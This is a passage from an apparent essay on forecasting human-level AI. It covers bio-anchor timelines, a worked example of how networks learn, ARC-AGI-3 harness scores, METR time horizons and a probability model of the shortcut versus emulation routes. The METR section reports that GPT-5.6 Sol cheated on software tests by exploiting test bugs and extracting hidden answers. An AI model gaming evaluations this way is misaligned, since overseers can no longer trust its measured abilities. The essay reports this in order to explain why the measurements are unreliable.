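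The same uncertainty about methods caused more of the error in Cotra's date than her anchors did. Alexander describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check the assumptions behind Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were fairly close. But she expected methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 200 per cent, a tripling. The combined growth from better methods and greater computing power was 3.6 times a year in the models and 10.7 times in the data.

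Effective computation takes about 22 years to increase by a factor of 10^12 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, but only about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, which also allows AI to speed up AI research, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. The 2030 forecast assumes that several fast trends will continue.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not directly measure and optimise their progress towards something nobody had built. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 network had become an easy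 task.

Yudkowsky was right that progress in methods could make the 2050 date too late. But Alexander finds that, as of 2026, the improvement has come from larger computers and steady gains in efficiency, without the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. He adds that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the model's estimate, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He thinks it is still hard to tell whether Cotra chose the anchors well or was lucky.

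Others had already obtained earlier dates by changing her inputs. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* lists three alternative sets of assumptions, with medians of about 2032, 2036 and 2041. The most aggressive set raises the lifetime anchor's weight from 5 to 16 per cent and cuts the evolution anchor's from 10 to 3 per cent, among other changes.

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Her main reason was that AI able to automate most AI research might be transformative enough, even if it could not yet do everything a remote worker can. In early 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt "much too conservative".

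Newer forecasts can use measurements that did not exist in 2020. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses tests by METR, which measures how long coding tasks take human experts and whether AI can complete them, to estimate the computation required. The forecasters must still extrapolate to tasks that no AI has yet completed, but they can start from the performance of existing systems rather than an estimate of the brain's computing power that may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

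## Deep learning as a third route

The AI systems that forecasters now measure come from deep learning rather than from either of the original routes, symbolic AI and brain emulation. Deep learning has produced far more capable machines than either, so it offers the best evidence so far on whether there is a shortcut to human-level machine intelligence.

### How a network learns

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. A simple function of the total then determines how strongly the neuron responds. To train a network of these neurons, a program repeatedly computes the network's prediction, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

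A network with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it has to predict a taxi fare from the distance:

fare = w × distance.

The only training example is a journey of 2 kilometres that cost £6. The weight w starts at 1, so the first prediction is £2, which is £4 too low. The program squares the error, which gives 16, and uses calculus to find how quickly the squared error changes as w changes:

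2 × (prediction − actual fare) × distance = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16.

The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. The program therefore raises w by a small fraction of 16. With a fraction of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. It then does the same again:

| Prediction | Weight | Predicted fare | Shortfall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | £2.00 | £4.00 | 16.00 |
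| Second | 1.80 | £3.60 | £2.40 | 5.76 |
| Third | 2.28 | £4.56 | £1.44 | 2.07 |
| Fourth | 2.57 | £5.14 | £0.86 | 0.75 |

Each adjustment removes 40 per cent of the remaining shortfall, so w gets closer to 3. Nobody programmed in the rate of £3 per kilometre, but the trained network will predict £15 for a 5-kilometre journey that wasn't in its training data. If the taxi also charges a fixed fee, the prediction will be wrong, because the fee can't be worked out from one example and a network with one weight couldn't represent it.

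A language model learns in the same way, with billions of weights. Its input is a passage of text, and its output is a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word or fragment that followed. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

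A third team that wanted to plan a journey from Leeds to Lisbon would train a network on a huge amount of text. The network would probably learn that travellers need passports, because so many people have written about them. The team would not have to enter the fact, as the symbolic programmers would, or scan the brain of someone who knew it. But the team would struggle to say which weights contain the fact.

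### From perceptrons to large networks

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it is a single artificial neuron that responds when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that perceptrons of this kind can't do some simple tasks, no matter how long they are trained.

The smallest task a perceptron can't do is to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold be t. The perceptron must not respond when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must respond to each input alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly responds when both inputs are on.

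Three neurons in two layers can do the task. One detects when at least one input is on, another detects when both are, and the third responds when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. When the output is wrong, the training program has to work out how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error.

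Backpropagation solves this problem by starting with the error at the output and calculating backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Several researchers devised versions of it, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training times rose dramatically as networks grew. He also doubted that anyone could supply the correct output for every training example, except in specialised tasks. Both criticisms were fair for the networks of the time.

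Opinion changed after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network, AlexNet, in an image recognition contest. It had about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, and they trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Language models later resolved Bostrom's other doubt, because they are trained to predict the next word, which ordinary text supplies without human labelling.

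### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from this history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by which he meant search and learning. He argued that researchers are tempted to build their own knowledge into a program because this improves it within the length of a typical project. But as computation gets cheaper, a general method that uses more of it eventually does better. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

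Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should therefore build into machines only the methods for discovering that complexity. Hanson holds a similar view of the mind but would copy its complexity from a brain rather than have a machine learn it, as Sutton would. The success of language models has so far supported Sutton's approach.

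The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the successes had all needed a great deal of human ingenuity. Image networks, for example, can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture partly because engineers designed the first layers to treat every position alike. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh et al., 2026) argues more broadly that the human contribution "relocates" as systems learn more, mostly to places where existing measures don't record it, and does not shrink.

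In a language model, the relocated contribution would include the human-written text itself, along with choosing the data, writing model answers and designing the tests used in reinforcement learning. Sutton could accept all this and still be right that hand-built theories of language or vision don't last. But the objection matters for the shortcut, because if so much of a network's ability comes from human writing and tests, progress may slow in areas where people can supply neither. The economist Brad DeLong raised a related question when he reprinted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025), asking which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply.

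### How much neuroscience went into it

Claim (a) is that researchers can find the principles of intelligence without mapping the brain. Deep learning did borrow from neuroscience. The artificial neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, is a drastic simplification of a nerve cell. The design of image networks goes back to experiments on cats, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells that respond to edges in one small part of the visual field. Reinforcement learning draws partly on research into how animals learn.

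Most of these ideas were available by the 1960s, long before anyone had mapped the connectome of even a worm. Later steps drew less on the brain. Bostrom described backpropagation as "biologically unrealistic", and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything like it. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation.

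Engineers have built very capable machines without a map of the brain, which is strong evidence for the practical part of claim (a). It is less clear that they have found the *principles* of intelligence, because they can't explain how a trained network does most of what it does. Deep learning may also lack something that only brain research will reveal, and nobody can rule this out until a machine reaches human level.

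### Computation and data

Claim (b) is that most of the brain's processing is dispensable. In a standard network, each weight takes about two operations for every fragment of text, one multiplication and one addition. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. If it produced ten fragments a second, which is faster than people speak, it needed

175 × 10^9 × 2 × 10 = 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

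This is about a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, but even a model that used a trillion weights for each fragment and produced a hundred fragments a second would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of his estimate.

Running one copy of a language model may therefore take less computation than a brain does. This gives some support to claim (b), but the comparison is loose. Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000, a brain also has to see and control a body, and the models can't yet do everything a person can. Recent models may also write many thousands of fragments of reasoning before answering a hard question.

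Training looks much less efficient. By a common estimate, children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Training the largest models has also taken more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right.

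Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first successful image networks, thinks that word counts underestimate what children take in. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying around 10 bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

That is around 50 times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text that he assumed for a large language model. On this view, children learn so quickly because they have more data, most of it visual. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so a person can do without most of that data. Evolution may explain more of the difference, since a baby's brain starts with a structure that has already proved useful.

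The version of claim (b) that the early symbolic researchers needed is therefore the least plausible. They hoped to reach human-level intelligence with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power, but deep learning began to succeed only when computation became plentiful. A weaker version, that a finished machine needs no more processing than a brain, remains plausible.

### What current systems can do

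ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a solution. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game.

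| Harness | What the model keeps between turns | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write for itself | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | $18,817 |

With the Standard harness, Astra loses any reasoning it didn't write down and may have to redo it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent through the Provider Adapter with the reasoning setting at "none", far more than its best result with the Standard harness.

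ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, because it gives them all the same interface. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the news site TNW, acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. Its higher score is still informative, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

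Through the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Astra was much less efficient in other ways. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, though this isn't directly comparable to a model's price, which also covers chips, staff and profit.

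METR, the group that times coding tasks, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the three-hour tasks in METR's collection, which does not mean that it can do everything a person can do in three hours.

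The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

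METR warns against reading too much into single values. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". One reason was a shortage of long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. The horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts, and The Decoder reports that METR trusted neither figure. METR also depends on the companies for access. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about Sol, and Anthropic could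 edit the text of the September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR (2026) signed off on the final version.

In November METR published results from a new collection of longer, more open-ended tasks. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR did see improvement in test design, rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly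 below the bar" a year earlier.

### Is this human-level?

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the work people do. DeLong's question about the limits of Sutton's lesson applies here too. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and it is much harder to use when people disagree about what a good answer is or have to wait months to find out whether an answer was good.

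Results from real work support this caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If these tasks resembled METR's, a model with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice, and argues that the gap is growing. He is right about the present gap, but OpenAI's figures don't suggest stagnation. In seven months, the success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones.

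The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data and that they confidently state falsehoods. Such failures are still easy to find. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the best model on a test of factual recall and invented answers scored 54, on a scale from −100 to +100. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 per cent on a demanding set of professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. The benchmark's designers wanted tasks at the limit of what models can manage, so this score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a typical professional would do.

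LeCun has a different objection. He thinks a system that learns mainly by predicting text won't acquire a good enough model of the physical world to plan in it, and he wants to train networks to predict the consequences of actions. This would still be deep learning, so he doubts language models without doubting the shortcut, and neither he nor Marcus wants to scan brains.

Current systems fall short of doing nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. They fail two-thirds of the tasks that take people most of a day, and a worker with that failure rate would not be doing the job. But it has become hard to blame this on an inability to handle anything new, since Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

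### The lead over emulation

Claim (c) is that a machine built by the shortcut will arrive before a working emulation does. On present evidence, deep learning is far ahead of emulation, since language models write software and carry on conversations, while nobody has yet emulated a roundworm.

An emulation may be of little use until it is complete, so deep learning could be more useful today without being closer to human-level intelligence. But a human connectome is still so far off that emulation could arrive first only if deep learning stalled for a long time just short of human level.

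If AI speeds up much more of neuroscience than the tracing of neurons, an emulation may arrive decades earlier. Its early arrival would hardly count against claim (c) if the AI doing the research had already reached human level.

### The return of symbols

Neural networks have not made symbolic methods obsolete. Today's models write programs, run them and use the results. They also write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, regardless of how the model found the proof.

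In Newell and Simon's terms, Lean supplies the test, and a trained network can be a much better generator of candidates than the ones in their programs. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is a neuro-symbolic system, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. A rule-based program deduces everything it can from a geometry problem, and when it gets stuck, a language model suggests a new point or line to add to the diagram.

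The most striking claim so far is that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used as their example of a problem that needs an unpredictable insight. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this in *AI #196* (2026), a weekly commentary, and adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the claim stands, a network has contributed to the kind of discovery that people thought hardest to mechanise. Lean can confirm that such a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to check that its opening statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

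Some critics think companies exaggerate such achievements. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, a September opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the mathematical results of the preceding months were less novel than they seemed. A formal checker can't settle that dispute, because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether its ideas are new.

Marcus believes that symbol manipulation was needed after all. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that networks lack an important feature of ordinary programs, the ability to apply a rule to any value of a variable. Suppose someone trains a simple network to copy binary numbers but shows it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, the network is likely to change the last digit to 0, because its training never included a 1 there. A one-line program that copies its input would get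 the digit right. Marcus regards AlphaGeometry, and language models that run code, as belated confirmation that networks need symbolic machinery.

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning take the opposing view in their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agree that symbolic reasoning matters but think a network can learn it, much as people learn arithmetic and logic, so engineers don't have to build it in.

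Astra's games provide some evidence for each side. In its notes, Astra recorded the rules of a game and the positions of objects in an algebraic shorthand it had devised. ARC Prize calls the results "compact symbolic world models". Astra did this without a code interpreter, which favours LeCun and Browning. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote a small library of programs for a maze game, including a route finder and a predictor of the guards' movements. Marcus can point out that those programs are conventional symbolic AI, even though Astra wrote them.

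Relying on outside tools doesn't prove that a network can't manipulate symbols, because mathematicians also use paper and computers. A better test of Marcus's view would be to take the tools away and see whether a network still applies a rule correctly in cases very unlike its training examples. Astra's results without a code interpreter are evidence against it, but only for small games with fixed rules.

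The games also bear on how a system finds a good representation for a new situation, the problem that Newell and Simon left open. Nobody gave Astra a notation in ARC-AGI-3, and it produced a workable one for each game.

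## How the shortcut assumption changes a timeline forecast

Someone who thinks a shortcut probably exists still has to estimate when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. The difficulty of that estimate depends on how much of the remaining work needs new insight and how much is what Armstrong and colleagues call grind.

### Dating grind and dating insight

Grind is fairly predictable even when the work is creative. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give the example of video games, which need design, art and a lot of testing. The release dates studios announce are often too optimistic but seldom absurd.

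The timing of insights is much harder to predict. MIRI repeats a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who told an audience in the early 1920s that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof that √2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. Within a few years, a mathematician had proved that √2^√2 is transcendental, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproven when MIRI told the story in 2013.

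Someone waiting for a shortcut to human-level machine intelligence doesn't know which ideas are missing, whereas Hilbert at least knew exactly what each proof had to establish. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that the problem would be less severe if any one of several different insights could lead to AI, but they add that a forecaster needs good grounds for assuming this.

Emulation looks easier to forecast. According to research Armstrong and colleagues summarise, experts judge best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Emulation divides into scanning, tracing and simulation, and forecasters can check their predictions about each as the work proceeds. For example, they can compare the volume of brain a team has mapped with the volume they expected.

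This advantage depends on the science being settled. In 2013, MIRI accepted that emulation might be largely a matter of engineering, but thought its arrival especially hard to predict while nobody had emulated even a roundworm. Nobody has yet done so. Until researchers know how to turn a scan into a working model, emulation also needs scientific insight, so nobody can schedule it like an ordinary engineering project.

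### Emulation as a latest date

Suppose the science were settled and engineers could calculate that they would finish a human emulation in 2075. Human-level machine intelligence would then arrive by 2075 at the latest, because a shortcut could only bring it forward. Even someone who rejected the shortcut assumption would have to accept that latest date. The calculation would not give an earliest date, since somebody might find a shortcut in 2030 or never.

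The argument is valid, but it needs a firm date for emulation, and there are three reasons to doubt that anyone has one.

The level of detail a brain emulation needs is unknown. If it has to include the states of protein complexes (level 8 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table) and not only the electrical state of each small part of a neuron (level 5), their estimated dates for sufficient hardware are 19 to 32 years later.

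Brain emulation also needs funding, and some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* thought that money was now more likely to go to commercially viable AI than to brain simulation. A promising shortcut may therefore push back the latest date. If the shortcut then stalled just below human level, emulation would be years behind the schedule that was supposed to guarantee success.

Finally, emulation may never work, a possibility that Sandberg's median of 2064 leaves out. A war or a ban could also stop its development. So a forecaster should replace the latest date with a cumulative probability for each year, which may level off well below 100 per cent.

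### A simple model

A forecaster can combine the two routes using three quantities:

- s is the probability that a workable shortcut exists.
- h is the yearly rate at which researchers find the shortcut if it exists. With h = 0.03, they have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it in any year in which they are still looking.
- E(t) is the probability that somebody has built a working human emulation within t years.

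If a shortcut exists, the probability that researchers are still looking for it after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The probability that it exists and they have found it is therefore s(1 − e^(−ht)). Human-level machine intelligence is still missing after t years only if both routes have failed so far. If the routes are independent, the forecaster can multiply their probabilities of failure and subtract the result from 1:

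P(t) = 1 − [1 − s(1 − e^(−ht))] × [1 − E(t)].

The values in the following example are invented. With h = 0.03 and t = 30, e^(−0.9) is about 0.41, so researchers have a 59 per cent chance of finding a shortcut that exists. If s = 0.8, the chance that a shortcut exists and they have found it is 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47. If emulation has a 30 per cent chance of success by then,

P(30) = 1 − (1 − 0.47) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.63.

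Calculating a median date requires a value of E for every year. Suppose the probability of emulation rises by one percentage point a year, which also gives 30 per cent after 30 years.

| Probability that a shortcut exists (s) | Human-level machine within 30 years | Median wait | Median wait if emulation never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 21 years | 33 years |
| 0.4 | 47% | 33 years | none |
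| 0 | 30% | 50 years | none |

With these values, the median date is 29 years later for someone who is sure there is no shortcut than for someone who gives the shortcut an 80 per cent chance. Two entries in the last column are empty because the probability of success never reaches one half in those cases. Someone who gives the shortcut a 40 per cent chance and emulation no chance therefore has no median date.

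How much s matters depends on h. With h = 0.03, raising s by ten percentage points adds about four points to P(30). With h = 0.01 it adds fewer than two, and with h = 0.1 nearly seven. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about whether a shortcut exists and still make similar forecasts for the next 30 years if both expect a slow search.

Emulation also has less effect on the forecasts of people who believe in the shortcut. Raising E(30) from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 20 percentage points to the forecast when s = 0, but only about 10 when s = 0.8.

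### What decades of failure should change

Every year in which researchers look for a shortcut and fail is some evidence that there isn't one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new value of s after T years of failure:

new s = s e^(−hT) ÷ [s e^(−hT) + (1 − s)].

The number before the division sign is the probability that a shortcut exists and researchers have missed it for T years. The number in square brackets adds the probability that no shortcut exists. With s = 0.8, h = 0.03 and T = 50, the calculation is

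0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.20) ≈ 0.47.

With h = 0.01, s falls only to 0.71, because a slow search would probably have failed for 50 years anyway.

The optimists of the 1960s expected a quick search. If one of them thought an existing shortcut had an even chance of being found within twenty years, the discovery rate h was about 0.035 per year. Someone with that view who put the probability s that a shortcut existed at 0.8 in 1960 should have lowered it to about 0.41 by 2010, after fifty years without finding one, if nothing else had affected the estimate.

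Failure to find a shortcut is evidence about both s, the probability that one exists, and h, the yearly chance of finding it if it does. Suppose a forecaster starts with s = 0.8 and considers h = 0.03 and h = 0.01 equally likely. After 50 years of failure, the forecaster should lower s to 0.62 and consider h = 0.01 nearly three times as likely as h = 0.03. The probability of finding the shortcut in the next 30 years falls from 34 per cent at the start to 22 per cent after the 50 years.

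These calculations treat all shortcuts as one, and so exaggerate what the failure of symbolic AI implied. Suppose that in 1960 a forecaster gave a symbolic shortcut a 60 per cent chance of existing and some other shortcut, such as neural networks, a 50 per cent chance, and treated the two as independent. The chance that at least one existed was

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8,

the same as before. Fifty years of failed symbolic research with h = 0.03 reduce the symbolic probability to 25 per cent. But neural networks had little funding for part of that time, and computers were too slow to train large ones. If this means that they had no fair trial, their probability stays at 50 per cent, and the chance that at least one shortcut exists is

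1 − 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63.

The forecaster should therefore have lowered s only to 0.63, not to 0.47. Symbolic AI's record was a good reason to doubt that programmers could write down the rules of thought, but a much weaker reason to conclude that somebody would have to copy a brain.

The formula is also limited because it assumes the search shows no progress until it succeeds. That assumption suits a search for a single missing idea, but not deep learning, whose systems have become steadily more capable without reaching human level. A forecaster should raise s and h in response to such progress, just as a convincing worm emulation would be a reason to raise E(t).

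### When the routes affect each other

The model assumes that success on one route is independent of success on the other. This is unrealistic, because some events would hold back both. MIRI's list of possible disruptions includes the end of Moore's law, the collapse of society, and a decision that it would be unwise to build such machines.

If the routes tend to fail together, a second route adds less to the chance of success than the formula implies. In the example with s = 0.8, the shortcut has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding within 30 years and emulation a 30 per cent chance. P(30) is 47 per cent if emulation succeeds only in futures where the shortcut also does, and 77 per cent if the two never succeed in the same future. The model's 63 per cent lies between these limits.

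Research on one route can also help the other. Brain research may lead to neuromorphic AI before anyone completes an emulation. If better brain maps raised h from 0.03 to 0.05, P(30) would go from 63 to 74 per cent.

Researchers might be able to build a brain-like machine with only part of what a full emulation requires. This matters even to a sceptic with s = 0, who thinks that nobody can avoid mapping the brain. The sceptic's 30 per cent counts only complete emulations, so it would be too low.

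AI can speed up emulation in turn, but this raises P(t) only if the AI doing the work is still below human level.

### The record of dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected. The predictions were made from 1950 onwards, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, usually by taking the forecaster's median or the middle of a range.

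Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. In 34 of the 95 predictions, the forecaster expected human-level machine intelligence 16 to 25 years later, which was the most common range. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their timescales followed much the same pattern as those of the rest.

The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death. Another theory is that about twenty years is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant for anyone to refute the prediction during the forecaster's current career. The cluster of predictions around twenty years fits this theory but doesn't prove it.

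A more charitable explanation is that someone who is certain a shortcut exists, and who thinks h is 0.035, should always expect a median wait of about 20 years, no matter how long researchers have been looking. In the same way, a player who needs to roll a six should expect the same wait after thirty failures as at the start. But this doesn't defend anyone who doubts that a shortcut exists, because they should expect a longer wait as the failures accumulate.

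The database's best-known result, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported it, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, five people, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

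Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers who work directly on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years. The specialists may know more about the subject, but people who expect early success also have more reason to enter the field. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, though he still saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

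The predictions were also less independent than one might assume from their number. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of a similar collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI adds that people who thought AI was near were probably more likely to publish a date. The record is therefore poor evidence about what most researchers believed, although it is good evidence that individual predictions are unreliable.

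### Which route current forecasts assume

*Futures with Digital Minds* is unusual because it asked experts to choose between routes. In February and March 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked which kind would come first:

| First digital mind | Median probability |
|---|---|
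| Machine learning system | 50% |
| None will ever exist | 20% |
| Brain simulation | 15% |
| Another type, such as a neuromorphic or quantum system | 10% |

The medians don't add up to 100 per cent because each comes from a separate set of answers. The order was different for the question of which systems could have experiences in principle, where brain simulations received a median of 88 per cent and machine learning systems 70 per cent. Bostrom had made a similar judgement about the routes to machine intelligence.

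The survey supports only a limited conclusion about human-level machine intelligence, because a machine might do a person's work without experiencing anything. The sample probably also overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important. Still, many of the reasons respondents gave also apply to intelligence, such as the much greater investment in machine learning and the slow progress of brain simulation.

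Most forecasts estimate P(t) as a whole without specifying a route, so nobody can tell from them how much probability a forecaster gave to the shortcut. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's latest median for AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026, was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. A brain emulation that met this standard would count as AGI, as would a language model.

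The 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Multiplying that by the 50 per cent chance implied by a median date gives a probability of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, so the median without that condition would be later. Lee contrasts the panel's careful definition with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly.

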